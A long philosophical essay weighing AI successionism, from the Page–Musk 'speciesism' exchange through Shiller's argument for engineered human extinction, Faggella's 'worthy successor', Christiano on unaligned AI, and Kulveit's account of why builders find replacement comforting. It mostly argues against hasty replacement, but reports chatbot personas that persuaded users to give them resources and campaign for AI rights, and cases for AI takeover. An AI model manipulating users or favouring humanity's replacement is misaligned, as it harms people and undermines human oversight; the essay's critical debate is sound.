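The charge of prejudice also fits badly when the AI doesn't exist yet. A couple who decide against having a child aren't prejudiced against the child, because no child exists. Similarly, someone who wants to delay building a superintelligence isn't giving its interests too little weight. Some philosophers would call the delay a loss because they think we have reason to create as many happy beings as we can. But few people apply this demanding view to their own families, and rejecting it isn't prejudice against AI.

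All this is mostly about killing. Equal consideration doesn't rule out a gentler end to humanity, in which people have fewer and fewer children. The accusation of prejudice has more force against someone who wants to prevent that, because she wants humans to continue to exist, as well as wanting nobody to harm those already alive.

### Is it wrong to side with humans?

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought it was perfectly reasonable to prefer humans. His essay "The Human Prejudice" was published in 2006, three years after his death. Williams agreed that humans have no importance to the universe, but only because the universe has no point of view from which anything could be important or unimportant. He argued that we care about human beings from a human point of view, which is the only one we have.

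De Garis concluded from the universe's indifference that we hardly matter. Williams would say that the universe has no point of view from which to judge us, so its indifference doesn't show that we are unimportant. The same objection applies to Sutton's "point of view of the universe", unless he means only impartiality, as Sidgwick did.

Williams also denied that siding with humans is like racism. Racists seldom appeal to skin colour alone. They add false claims about intelligence or character, which mostly serve as excuses. Someone who helps a stranger because "he's a human being" doesn't need any such claim. This difference is real, but it may help Williams less than he hoped, because a reason that nobody feels any need to defend could be either sound or a prejudice so widespread that nobody has challenged it.

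In Williams's best-known example, wise, fair and kind aliens arrive on Earth. After studying our history, they conclude that we are incurably destructive and that this part of the universe would be better off without us. Williams thought "Which side are you on?" would be the only question left to ask someone who agreed with the aliens and offered to help them.

Singer replied that people have asked this question in many ethnic and national conflicts, and that belonging to a group doesn't make the group right. Being German didn't make it wrong to oppose the German government in 1940. But that government was killing people, whereas Williams's human is refusing to be removed. Loyalty is a much better reason for refusing to help destroy your own side than for attacking someone else.

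But if humans may prefer humans because they are human, machines with their own point of view may presumably prefer machines. Williams gives people a reason to resist replacement without giving a superintelligence any reason to spare them. Anyone who relies on his argument should therefore be particularly careful about building something powerful that isn't on our side.

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery defends the preference more directly, arguing that people may simply prefer their own kind to continue. A mother who saves her daughter from a fire before a stranger's daughter isn't claiming that hers is the better child, and she doesn't have to argue for her choice first. Similarly, people can want a human future without proving that humans are the best beings that could exist. If they needed such proof, they would have to give up the planet whenever somebody invented a better being.

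The obvious reply is that a white supremacist also says he prefers his own kind. So having the preference doesn't justify it, and it matters what people do with it. A Welsh speaker may want her grandchildren to speak Welsh, and work hard for it, without wronging anyone who speaks English, but she would wrong English speakers if she tried to keep them out of the hospital. Wanting humanity to continue is like wanting the language to continue. Torturing digital minds for fun because they aren't human would be like keeping people out of the hospital, and Panickssery's argument is compatible with condemning it. Some cases in between are harder, such as if humans and machines both needed the same electricity to survive. Partiality might then justify putting ourselves first, but it is unclear by how much.

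In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that he first thought Page's and Musk's values were irreconcilable, but then found he could imagine futures that would put him on either side. In one, AIs resemble science-fiction robots, with recognisable hopes and dreams. They live peacefully beside humans for a while, then settle the galaxy and remember us fondly. In the other, an AI without consciousness kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, because it was built with no other goal. He expects something in between. If Page was picturing the first future and Musk the second, they were disagreeing about what would happen, and neither needed to be prejudiced.

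For a future without humans to be acceptable, Alexander would want the AIs to be conscious. He would also prefer them to be separate individuals rather than one hive mind, and hopes they would care about art, science and philosophy. He doesn't think we can rely on merging with AIs, as Page reportedly thought we could. For about ten years after a computer beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a human and a computer working together could beat a computer alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects any period in which human-machine hybrids are the best minds to be similarly short, and to end before anyone can merge.

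Alexander would still object even if the AIs met all his conditions. He too imagines aliens, but his are coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources. They are more advanced than we are and presumably just as conscious, yet he bets that even Page would want to fight them off. He asks whether it was racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. He thinks the rights to life, liberty and property override any comparison of merit, and that aliens who would violate those rights aren't as superior as they think.

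This is probably the best answer to the charge, because it doesn't favour humans. By the same reasoning, it would be wrong for humans to exterminate peaceful aliens. But the argument gives no grounds for objecting to a replacement that nobody forces on us. Alexander seems to accept this, since in the happier of his two futures humans may die out because robots are more fun than real relationships. Someone who finds that ending terrible needs Williams's or Panickssery's argument instead. The argument also depends on what counts as force. If machines bought all the farmland at market prices and people could no longer afford to eat, nobody would have stolen anything, but few of the hungry would call the outcome voluntary.

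### Who has to justify himself

In Tegmark's account, Musk asked why Page was so sure that digital life wouldn't destroy everything we care about. Calling Musk a speciesist doesn't answer this question. Suppose villagers ask an engineer whether the dam he is building above their houses will hold, and he tells them they are prejudiced against the people in the city who need the electricity. Even if they are prejudiced, the dam may still burst.

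The accusation does, however, change who is on the defensive. We normally expect someone who wants to risk other people's lives to justify it. After Page's accusation, Musk was the one explaining himself, and he accepted the charge. "I'm fully a specist" is a good line on television, but it concedes too much. He could have said that he would give a machine's suffering the same weight as a person's, and that he would still like an answer about the dam. Instead they argued about whether it is all right to like humans, and Page could avoid the original question without winning that argument.

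Ryder and Singer had used the word against the stronger side, the people who owned the laboratories and farms. Page could say he was doing the same, because companies can now copy, sell or delete an AI at will. But then he should have criticized the companies first, including his own, rather than a guest who feared being wiped out. And if machines become superintelligent, humans will be the weaker side.

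The accusation has an obvious attraction for someone building AI, because it lets him see himself as freeing an oppressed class rather than gambling with other people's lives, and see his critics as bigots. That could well make human displacement easier to accept. But there is no evidence that this is why Page built AI. Google had plenty of commercial reasons, and if the party was in 2015, Google had bought DeepMind more than a year before anyone is known to have heard him use the word.

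Musk also had a flattering role in the story, as the defender of humanity, yet he helped to found OpenAI and later started xAI. Metz and colleagues point out that the people who say they are most worried about AI are among those most determined to build it, because they believe that they alone can make it safe. Musk's October 2026 post about the "biological bootloader" also sounds much like Page's side of the reported poolside exchange.

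## When a successor would be worth having: the arguments for and against

Musk asked Page why he was so confident that digital minds wouldn't destroy everything we care about, and nobody who has described their argument reports a good answer. A few other people have tried to find one by asking what an AI would have to be like before humanity should be glad to hand it the future.

### The flame and the torch

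Dan Faggella, who organised the New York symposium, calls such an AI a worthy successor. In his talk, he compared consciousness to a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to a torch carrying it. Vox reports that he asked the audience whether we are the best torch. The argument is that if AI could take the flame much further, and have blissful experiences we could never dream of, we should let it.

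Faggella's two main criteria for a worthy successor are consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis. Biologists use this word for the way living things continually rebuild themselves, but Faggella uses it for the ability to keep gaining new powers and new kinds of experience. He calls the whole range of such powers "potentia", a word from the philosopher Spinoza. He thinks most of what is valuable has yet to appear, just as music did not yet exist when the cleverest animals on Earth were worms.

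Neither criterion requires kindness, so a tyrant who was conscious, enjoyed his work and kept getting better at it would satisfy both. Faggella could reply that we have no idea what a far greater mind ought to value, just as a worm has no idea what humans ought to value. But in that case we can't judge that such a mind is worthy either. He also has to assume that a greater mind's experiences are worth more than ours, and that this can make up for whatever happens to billions of people.

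Faggella's politics are more cautious than his philosophy. He has called the present race to build AGI reckless and wants international coordination. The podcast London Futurists describes his idea of a "political singularity", the moment when the public realises that the most important political question is whether, and on what conditions, humanity should create an AI with godlike powers. His interview series, The Trajectory, includes episodes on governing AGI, one of them with the campaigner Connor Leahy on "slamming the brakes" on the arms race. This is consistent with Faggella's philosophy, because someone who wants a good successor has as much reason as anyone else to fear a bad one. He and Leahy disagree mainly about what should happen after the race has been halted.

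On The Trajectory, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, offered a much milder idea of a worthy successor. He had in mind a civilisation that has grown wiser, not a single entity. In his account, that civilisation could be humanity itself, with AI as tools that might help us think more clearly.

### Better lives from the same resources

Faggella mostly describes what a successor should be like. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that we ought to make way for one. He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with any morally relevant trait they choose, including consciousness, love and a sense of humour, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out our vices. Evolution shaped us to survive and not to be happy, so we get old and ill, want things we can't have, and are cruel to each other, but the minds we create needn't have these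 problems.

Shiller then starts from a view most people accept, that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by wrecking the climate for future generations. The wrong is hard to explain as harm to those generations, because burning all the coal would also change who is born. People would move to different places, meet different partners and have different children. Most of those born into the hotter world would owe their existence to our decision, so they couldn't complain that it made them worse off than they would have been. If burning the coal is still wrong, as it surely is, the reason must be that we chose a future with worse lives when we could have had one with better lives. Shiller thinks it is then difficult to explain why we must avoid the worse future but needn't choose the better one, when choosing it would require comparatively little sacrifice.

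The last step is that the land, energy and raw materials that support human beings could instead support artificial beings with much better lives. Once that is possible, Shiller concludes, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race". He imagines this happening gently, without force or suicide. Each human generation would be smaller than the one before, and the last people would have their artificial children for company. He doesn't say whether this would be a duty or just "the good and decent thing" to do. He finds it about as plausible that we should end all animal life too, since wild animals suffer so much.

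He deals well with some obvious objections. He says that if a good life needs obstacles, we can build them in, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount of misery. Parents don't teach their children to mismanage money so that they'll value solvency later. If someone proposes improving humans instead, he answers that our bodies are hard to repair and would still need a lot of farmland.

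Shiller's answer on diversity creates a bigger problem for his argument. He allows that if a species is worth preserving for its own sake, we could keep a token number of humans in small communities. But ten million people would need only about one eight-hundredth of what humanity uses now. If artificial beings can spare that much, they would gain almost nothing by replacing the remaining humans too. The Earth also catches only about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so machines that could live in space would lose very little by leaving the planet to humans. So the choice Shiller describes between humans and better beings arises only while both need the same resources.

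Shiller may also underestimate how much we would lose. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what we do, such as cancer research or writing books, would seem pointless if we knew humanity would end soon after our deaths. Shiller could say that the artificial heirs would carry on the research and read the books. That would be enough for some people, but others would feel that they had been working for their grandchildren, and his principle calls for sacrifice only where the loss is comparatively small.

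Shiller admits that readers may take his paper as a reductio, an argument whose absurd conclusion shows that an assumption is wrong. The second assumption, that we can build minds without our vices, is an obvious candidate to reject. It is close to assuming that we can solve the alignment problem, and he gives little reason to think that this will be easy.

### An AI nobody managed to align

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, started from the opposite assumption in his 2018 essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?". He supposed that we fail to build an AI that tries to do what we want, and asked whether the AI we build instead might still do something good with the universe.

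Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor has to be at least 90% as good as an aligned AI. He thinks some unaligned AIs would meet this demanding standard.

His reasoning is easiest to follow with an example about aliens. Many people feel it would be wrong to ruin the inhabitants of Alpha Centauri for our own benefit, just as it would be wrong to ruin another country. Suppose we built our AI by simulating an Earth until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, and then let its people out to run our world. If every civilisation did this instead of risking extinction, they would all in effect be swapping worlds. Selfish civilisations would cheat by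 accepting a new world without giving up their own. But we could test the simulated people first, and let them out only if they would give up their own world for somebody else in the same way.

Christiano concedes that this is "completely insane" and hopeless as a practical way to build AI. He uses it to argue that being unaligned doesn't automatically make an AI worthless. The argument offers little reassurance about the systems companies are building now, which didn't evolve in a simulated world and haven't passed any such test. He is also thinking mainly about what happens to other stars and galaxies, not to us on Earth, so even a good successor in his sense might treat us badly.

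He distinguishes whether an AI's own life has value from whether it would do good with its power, which compassionate people tend to confuse. A dog's life has value, for example, but that doesn't make a dog fit to govern. For the long-term future, he thinks an AI's preferences matter far more than its experiences. In 2018 he guessed that an unaligned AI would recover about a quarter of the value we lose by failing to align it, though he thought more reflection might change that to zero or to more than 90%. He therefore treated a good unaligned successor as a plan B and preferred an aligned AI, which would let us think longer before doing anything irreversible.

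### A world with nobody in it

All three of these arguments fail if the successor creates a world without experiences. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a society of economic miracles with nobody to benefit from them, and called it "a Disneyland with no children". Ordinary competition could produce such a society. If some digital workers have feelings and others do the same jobs more cheaply without any, companies would copy the cheaper ones, and eventually there might be no feelings left.

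This is especially awkward for Faggella, because his second criterion could undermine his first. An AI that keeps rebuilding itself to gain power might get rid of its consciousness if being conscious wasted energy, and it would then no longer be a worthy successor.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a 2024 essay, argues that we have no good reason to expect aligned AIs to be more conscious than unaligned ones. Unaligned AIs might also be more conscious than humans, or more eager to fill the universe with happy minds, which few humans show much interest in doing. These possibilities weigh against the objection that humans are certainly conscious and unaligned AIs only probably so. The essay finds no clear reason for someone who cares only about total happiness to prefer aligned AI, though it does find alignment clearly good for people who are alive now.

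This reply is fair, but uncertainty in both directions isn't a reason to go ahead. If we keep control and are wrong about machine consciousness, we can go on studying it and change course, whereas if humanity is gone and the machines that replaced us aren't conscious, nobody will be left to notice the mistake. Shiller accepts that it is "very reasonable" to doubt whether we could ever know that an artificial mind was conscious. He is right to warn that better science might remove this doubt, but it hasn't yet.

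Some people in the industry seem willing to accept a successor with much less than consciousness. At drinks after the symposium, a researcher from one of the major AI companies told Vox's reporter that it would be all right if humans didn't survive, because AIs had learned from human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on. Latin textbooks preserve the spirit of ancient Rome in the same sense, and that kind of survival is little consolation for dying out.

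### Almost the right values

A conscious successor could still waste the future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, argued in "Value is Fragile" (2009) that losing even one part of human values could ruin the rest. He compared this to dialling nine of the ten digits of a phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to somebody who is 90% like your friend. For example, a mind with nearly all our values but no boredom might find the single best possible experience and repeat it indefinitely.

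This makes Shiller's plan to leave out our vices look riskier. His list of human defects includes wanting what we can't have. An engineer who tried to remove that trait might well remove boredom too, since bored people are dissatisfied with something they already have.

Yudkowsky doesn't show that every change in values would be fatal, and he didn't claim to. People in different centuries have valued very different things and still had lives worth living. The 2024 essay objects that the usual picture of unaligned AI, a machine that turns the galaxy into paperclips, is a stereotype. That may well be true, because an AI that learned from human writing is unlikely to have completely random goals. But such an AI needn't be like a child either. Christiano suggests it could be like a corporation, such as an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe maximising some strange goal derived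 from profit. He doesn't think either comparison is accurate, only that the corporation is no worse a guess than the child.

We would also find it hard to tell whether an AI was a worthy successor. Christiano worried in 2018 that companies would soon be able to design AIs to win our sympathy. He imagined a PepsiCo that seemed more human than people do, where anyone who doubted it looked like a moral monster. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* adds evidence from ChatGPT 4o, a chatbot that some users became very attached to. Some of its personas persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, though hardly anyone would have wanted 4o to run the future. Kulveit argues that an AI can get much better at persuading people without making any progress in moral philosophy. As AIs become more persuasive, people's belief that one of them is worthy will therefore be weaker evidence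 that it is.

### Plastic trees

The blog No Set Gauge uses a parable to attack the idea of a better replacement. A man walking in a forest meets a "Forest Successionist", who offers him plastic plants and drones that will have more of whatever he likes about the real thing. The man says he likes the way plants grow and smell, the bugs that live in them, and the sound of leaves in the wind. The successionist promises to increase each of these with nanotechnology, and accuses him of depriving future generations of "infinitely plantier plants".

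According to the blog, nobody can list what is good about a forest, let alone love, so completely that a machine could maximise the list without losing anything of value. Technical terms don't solve this problem. Random noise is as complex as anything can be on one standard measure, the length of the shortest program that would produce a thing, so maximising complexity, which some people say is what matters, could produce noise. Maximising entropy would disperse everything into gas. Faggella's "potentia" avoids such results mainly because he hasn't defined it precisely enough for anyone to maximise it.

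One of Faggella's defenders replied under the post that Faggella isn't proposing a quantity to maximize without limit. On this reading, Faggella is asking what kind of process should shape the future, and he doesn't assume that the answer is AI. That makes him sound much more like Carlsmith, but it fits less well with his remark to an audience that trying to preserve the human species as it is would be silly.

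Another reader thought the parable was rigged, because plastic trees are obviously worse. He described a better forest, with trees the size of redwoods that grow their own handholds, peaches and walnuts overhead, glowing mushrooms to see by at night, no mosquitoes, and bears that never attack anyone. He wouldn't want every forest to be like this, but he would happily give up some ordinary ones for it. He added that most American forests are the result of centuries of logging, so calling them natural is a weak defence.

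He is right that we can imagine real improvements, and the parable doesn't rule them out. But his forest is better for the people who walk in it. Succession replaces those people as well as the trees, so they can't say whether they like the new forest.

The same reader also described a gentler route, in which someone fifty years from now might find a future version of the chatbot Claude so compassionate, intelligent and poetic that he would rather have it continue as his descendant than have children. If you expect to agree with him then, and don't expect anyone to have tricked you, why not agree now? You could agree now that it would be fine under those conditions, but it would still be sensible to wait and see whether they hold, particularly the one about not being tricked.

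A third reader felt no more attached to the humans of ten thousand years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, and didn't count either as "us". It is hard to argue someone out of this feeling, but it is a reason to be indifferent between the two futures, not to prefer the AIs. Someone who is indifferent can easily let the people who do care have their way.

### The people already here

Shiller compares possible futures by the lives they contain, which makes sense when nobody in them exists yet. But about eight billion people already exist, and killing them would take something from each of them that creating happy machines could not restore. Shiller agrees that nobody should be forced out, so his argument doesn't support a violent takeover. Nor does it support the proposal of the biologist at the symposium drinks, who wanted to let AI direct its own evolution and ours, and said that only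 a select group of people would make it through.

It is unclear, though, whether voluntary extinction is possible. Shiller respects people's right to have children if they choose. Suppose 99% of humanity accepts his argument and has none, while the remaining 1%, about 80 million people, have three children per couple and pass on their attitudes. Each generation is then half as large again as the last:

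80 million × 1.5ⁿ = 8 billion, so n ≈ 11.4 generations

At thirty years a generation, the population would return to eight billion in about 340 years. So Shiller's proposal requires either nearly everyone to agree, generation after generation, or someone to stop the people who don't.

Kulveit makes a similar point about legitimacy. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so he thinks the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery. He also says that people today have no right to decide on extinction for all the humans who might come later, and that ending the line would betray the countless generations who struggled before us. These last two arguments are weaker. The coal example suggests that people who never exist can't be wronged. And Minsky thought our debt to past generations was a reason to build mechanical heirs, so that their effort wouldn't be wasted.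 Our ancestors left no instructions, so it is much easier to find out what people alive now want than what they would have wanted.

A successionist might object that nobody ever consents to the future. Nobody voted on the printing press or the internet, and both changed the lives of people who disliked them. But those people were still around to complain, pass laws and teach their children differently. The case for asking people first gets stronger the more completely and permanently a change removes their power to respond.

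### What should humans become?

Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, answers Faggella by asking who the better species would be more valuable to. She thinks value is always value to someone, "and we're valuable to us". Her argument is close to Bernard Williams's defence of siding with humans. It works well against the comparison of humanity to a torch, because people don't live in order to carry consciousness from one place to another, the way a torch exists to carry a flame for somebody else.

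Samuel's argument works less well against Shiller, whose case doesn't depend on a cosmic point of view. He can say that an artificial being's life would be valuable to that being, and that there could be many more such lives, all better than ours. Samuel would then have to add that replacing people deprives them of a great deal, whereas a being we never create misses nothing. Some philosophers deny the second claim.

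Pope Leo takes a firmer line in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his 2026 encyclical (a formal letter to the Church). He writes that in the age of AI "ours is the pressing duty to remain profoundly human". Samuel takes this kind of humanism to mean that we should use technology to cure disease and similar ills but not to enhance the species. She finds that inadequate because "human" has never been a fixed category; even the switch to farming changed the shape of our jaws. Crealectics' *The Naivety of Transhumanists* (2019) replies to Shiller in much the same way, arguing that people have been making themselves more artificial, and better off, since they invented language and writing.

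These examples weaken the view that humans should never change, but they don't support replacing humans, since the people who learned to write were still there afterwards, and so were their children. Samuel wants a humanism that helps us decide which changes to welcome, and she admits that classical humanism offers no good way to do so.

The Pope's appeal to dignity has one advantage over hers. Kant held that something with dignity, unlike something with a price, has no equivalent that could replace it. If people have dignity in this sense, it rules out Shiller's exchange, however good the successors' lives would be. Shiller would presumably ask what gives us dignity. If it is our ability to reason or feel, a conscious AI would have dignity too, and couldn't be exchanged for a better one either.

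Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, is also a humanist, but she rejects what she calls the "naive version" of humanism. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she argues that talk of "superhuman" AI leaves out what is most important about being human. A pocket calculator is superhuman at long division, but that doesn't make it a worthy successor to humanity. Someone who ranks people and machines on a single scale of ability assumes that ability is what makes a life worth having. The argument doesn't rule out a machine that cares about things and has a life of its own, but better test scores aren't evidence that a machine does either.

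### What haste would have to gain

Kulveit charges that successionists defend the modest claim that some possible successor would be worth having, then behave as if the succession that now looks likely would be good. This charge is important because most of these objections allow the modest claim. It fits the cheerful researcher at the drinks much better than it fits Shiller and Christiano, who keep the two claims apart, or Faggella, who mostly does too, since he wants governments to slow things down.

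Kulveit would leave the decision to a wiser humanity. He thinks individual people could become much smarter and wiser than they are now, and that humanity as a whole could improve even more. If people at their best decided after long reflection to hand over to AI, that would be quite different from letting competition push us into it. We also understand so little about consciousness and value that we might destroy something irreplaceable without knowing it was there. If we wait, we can still choose replacement later, but we couldn't undo it once it happened.

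An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Let V be the value of a really good future, whether it belongs to a worthy successor or to whatever else a wise humanity would choose. Suppose that if we let machines replace us now, there is a 50% chance that they are conscious and a 20% chance that they have good values, and that the future is worth nothing unless both are true. If we wait, suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity survives to make the choice, and a 90% chance that it then chooses well:

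Replacement now: 0.5 × 0.2 × V = 0.1V

Waiting: 0.8 × 0.9 × V = 0.72V

V appears on both sides, so it cancels. Even if Faggella is right that a successor's experiences would be unimaginably wonderful, making V a million times larger wouldn't strengthen the case for haste. Replacement now would be better only if delay itself destroyed more than 86% of the value, since 0.1 ÷ 0.72 is about 0.14. The 80% already accounts for the risk that we don't survive. Other losses from delay should be tiny, because a century is a ten-millionth of a future that lasts a billion years. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that, for someone who wants to maximise total happiness, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

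A successionist would dispute several of the assumptions, most simply the two low probabilities for the machines. Someone who was 90% sure that the machines would be conscious and 80% sure of their values would get 0.72V for replacement now, the same as for waiting. But nobody has the very good evidence needed to be that sure.

He could also say that the machines needn't be conscious, because an AI with good values but no feelings might fill the universe with happy, conscious beings. That removes the 0.5 and doubles the value of replacement to 0.2V, but delay would still have to destroy 72% of the value. Or he could reject the idea that anything short of success is worth nothing. If the successor is worth a quarter of V, as Christiano guesses, delay would have to destroy about 65%.

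But a future can also be worse than nothing. In the example, the chance that the machines are conscious and have bad values is 40% (0.5 × 0.8). If that led to enough suffering to make the future worth −0.25V, the expected loss would be 0.1V, which would cancel the whole benefit of replacing us now.

The successionist has a better argument in disputing the figures for waiting. Humans have often chosen badly, and if the chance of choosing well were only one in eight, waiting would also be worth 0.1V. Sutton would go further and deny that humanity can make such a choice, because nobody is in a position to make it on everyone's behalf. If he is right, "waiting" just means that replacement happens later and with less planning. This is probably the most serious dispute, and it is more about politics than the moral worth of machines.

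Keeping humans in charge could also be terrible for AIs. Faggella's defender, commenting on No Set Gauge's post, asked what would follow if human control meant enormous suffering for them. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep them aligned without mistreating them. Successionists can fairly count this against human control. But the problem comes from creating such systems, and we can avoid most of it by waiting to create them.

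The calculation also leaves out any rights of people alive now, because V measures only how good the future would be. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be replaced against their will would object even if the calculation had shown haste to be better.

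## How a builder's need for significance could make replacement acceptable

If the case for replacing humanity soon is as weak as it looks, something other than the arguments may be drawing builders to it. Jan Kulveit thinks successionism will spread because it makes people feel better, especially those who build AI. He made this argument in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2025. Memetics is the study of how ideas spread as people copy them from each other.

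### An idea that makes the work easier to live with

Kulveit starts from predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and tries to keep its errors small. On this theory, a conflict between two of a person's own beliefs is also a kind of error. Psychologists call the discomfort it causes cognitive dissonance. The builder described at the start, who wants to be a hero but knows the risks, feels it strongly. If an idea relieves it, he will probably repeat that idea to colleagues with the same problem. Such an idea can arise without anyone designing it, because people try out many variations on old ideas and tend to pass on the ones that comfort them.

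Kulveit lists four other sources of discomfort. Progress in AI is sad even if nobody dies, because it may make human skill and achievement irrelevant. The thought of extinction is dreadful. People don't want to be on the losing side of history. And we have learned from a few centuries of useful inventions that technology makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with a technology that might kill us. He expects the discomfort to grow as AGI gets closer, and to be strongest among people socially close to its development.

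Successionism relieves all five. It lets the builder see himself as a hero on the winning side. It also makes the end of humanity less dreadful to him, because he believes something wonderful will follow, and makes his own obsolescence a small part of a magnificent story.

Kulveit thinks people build successionism from existing ideas. Some are low opinions of humanity, such as Dan Faggella's remark on Twitter about "dumb apes". Others are the campaign against speciesism, the image of AI as our children, and the belief that history has a direction. Kulveit adds the admiration for strength found in Italian fascism, and quotes the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in which the investor Marc Andreessen writes that we are "conquerors". But in the same passage Andreessen writes that humans will always be the masters of technology. That is nearly the opposite of successionism, so someone can hold one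 of these ideas without being close to accepting it.

Chatbots may spread the idea too. Kulveit argues that people are more likely to keep a chatbot persona going and share it if it claims to be conscious or forms a bond with them. Such personas often talk about partnership between humans and AI or about cosmic evolution. Companies counter this by training their models to seem harmless, and he doesn't claim to know which influence is stronger.

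All of this is theory, since Kulveit didn't survey any builders, count any successionists or measure anybody's discomfort. One commenter on the post thought he had wrongly assumed that successionists feel as he does. The commenter believed that most of them take it for granted that progress is good and never seriously consider the downsides, so they have no fear or sadness to relieve. If so, Kulveit's account fails for the people it should explain best. Another commenter, who argued that powerful AI would at least leave something intelligent orbiting the sun, said he didn't work in AI and so didn't face the temptations Kulveit describes.

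Kulveit could answer that the other sources of discomfort also affect people outside AI, which is roughly what he told a reader who thought the theory covered only a small minority. But if the theory includes a source of discomfort that applies to nearly everyone, it is hard to prove wrong.

Another reader asked what memetics adds to motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true. It adds little when explaining a single builder. For groups, it adds the claim that a comforting idea will become common among builders even if most could never have thought of it themselves.

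Psychologists have tested several of the processes that could make such an idea comforting. The participants in the experiments described here were students, voters, prison staff and militants, not AI developers.

### Changing your mind to match your work

Leon Festinger proposed the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. In an experiment published two years later, he and James Carlsmith had students do an hour of very dull tasks, such as turning pegs on a board, and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next student that it was fun. Afterwards, the students paid $1 rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. Festinger argued that $20 is a good enough reason to lie, but someone who lies for $1 has no such excuse, so he feels better if he decides that the tasks weren't so bad.

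This result makes the theory harder to apply to AI. Leading AI companies pay very well, and a large salary is a strong reason to do work you have doubts about. If the theory is right, the best-paid builders should have the least need to believe that their work is noble, and successionism should appeal more to people who work on AI for little money.

Later researchers mostly varied how free people felt, not how much they were paid. In 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper had students who opposed an alcohol ban on campus write in favour of one. They reminded some students that they were free to refuse, and simply told others to write. The students who felt free to refuse changed their minds far more. Psychologists often report such differences as *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the usual spread within a group, and call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. In this study *d* was 2.40,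 which would put the average student in one group above about 99% of the other, but each group had only ten students.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment with 4,898 people at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Students wrote in favour of something they opposed, such as higher tuition fees, either after a reminder that it was voluntary or on plain instructions. A third group wrote about something neutral. After exclusions, 3,822 people remained in the main analysis. The results were:

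- Free to refuse, compared with instructed: *d* = −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04)
- Free to refuse, compared with neutral essay: *d* = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.34)

So feeling free made no detectable difference, though dissonance theory predicts that it should. Writing the essay did make people somewhat more favourable to the position they argued for. Dissonance might still explain this, but a simpler explanation is that people who have to think of good arguments for something find some of them convincing. The same could easily happen at an AI company, where an engineer who spends a year telling customers and journalists why superintelligence will be wonderful may come to believe it without ever feeling guilty.

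Defenders of the theory replied that the students on plain instructions had also felt fairly free, rating their freedom to refuse at 4.44 on a nine-point scale, against 6.50 for those who got the reminder. Perhaps, then, both groups felt dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answer that in nine earlier studies the group with less choice had felt even freer, and the researchers had still reported results that supported the theory. They agree that they haven't disproved the theory, since they tested only one way of producing dissonance. But they add that people can relieve dissonance in many ways, such as deciding that the matter is trivial or blaming their discomfort on something else, which makes the theory hard to refute. Kulveit's account has the same weakness, because a builder can relieve discomfort with successionism or with any more ordinary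 excuse.

*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, discusses evidence from outside the laboratory, including military conscription, fraternity hazing and failed prophecies. In the best-known case of a failed prophecy, Festinger and two colleagues joined a small group that expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and a flying saucer to rescue them. According to their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), when the flood didn't come, the committed members believed more firmly and started looking for converts. But Thomas Kelly, who examined Festinger's papers, argued in 2025 that the group largely gave up its beliefs and that the researchers had interfered in its affairs. This classic example may therefore not show people clinging to a belief against the evidence.

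If dissonance works as Festinger thought, it could help explain how someone who already builds AI comes to find the loss of humanity acceptable. This explanation doesn't depend on the work offering the builder a cosmic role. It also can't explain why anyone took the job, because the belief forms after the work has begun.

### Living on through machines

The anthropologist Ernest Becker argued in *The Denial of Death* (1973) that people are terrified because they know they will die, and that cultures help them by offering ways to be a hero, to matter in a way that outlasts their bodies. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called this symbolic immortality. A person can get it from children, books or buildings, religion, or belonging to something lasting such as a nation. A superintelligence that might go on thinking for millions of years would be a very good source of it, and de Garis plainly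 saw it that way when he compared an artilect to a pyramid.

If a builder sees AI as his legacy and feels that part of him will live on in the machines, humanity's disappearance looks to him less like an ending and more like a parent's death, which is sad but leaves children behind.

In the 1980s, the American psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon turned Becker's ideas into terror management theory. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something harmless, such as watching television. Everyone then reads one essay praising their country and another criticising it. The theory predicts that thinking about death will make people like the patriotic essay more and the critical one less, because they get symbolic immortality from their country.

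In *From the Grave to the Cradle*, Wisman and Goldenberg (2005) tested whether thoughts of death also make people want children. In three studies, men who had thought about death wanted more children than men in the comparison groups, but women did not. The researchers suspected that this was because women were worried about their careers, so in a fourth study they emphasised that children and a career are compatible. Women who had thought about death then wanted more children too. Wisman and Goldenberg conclude that wanting children can be a defence against the fear of death.

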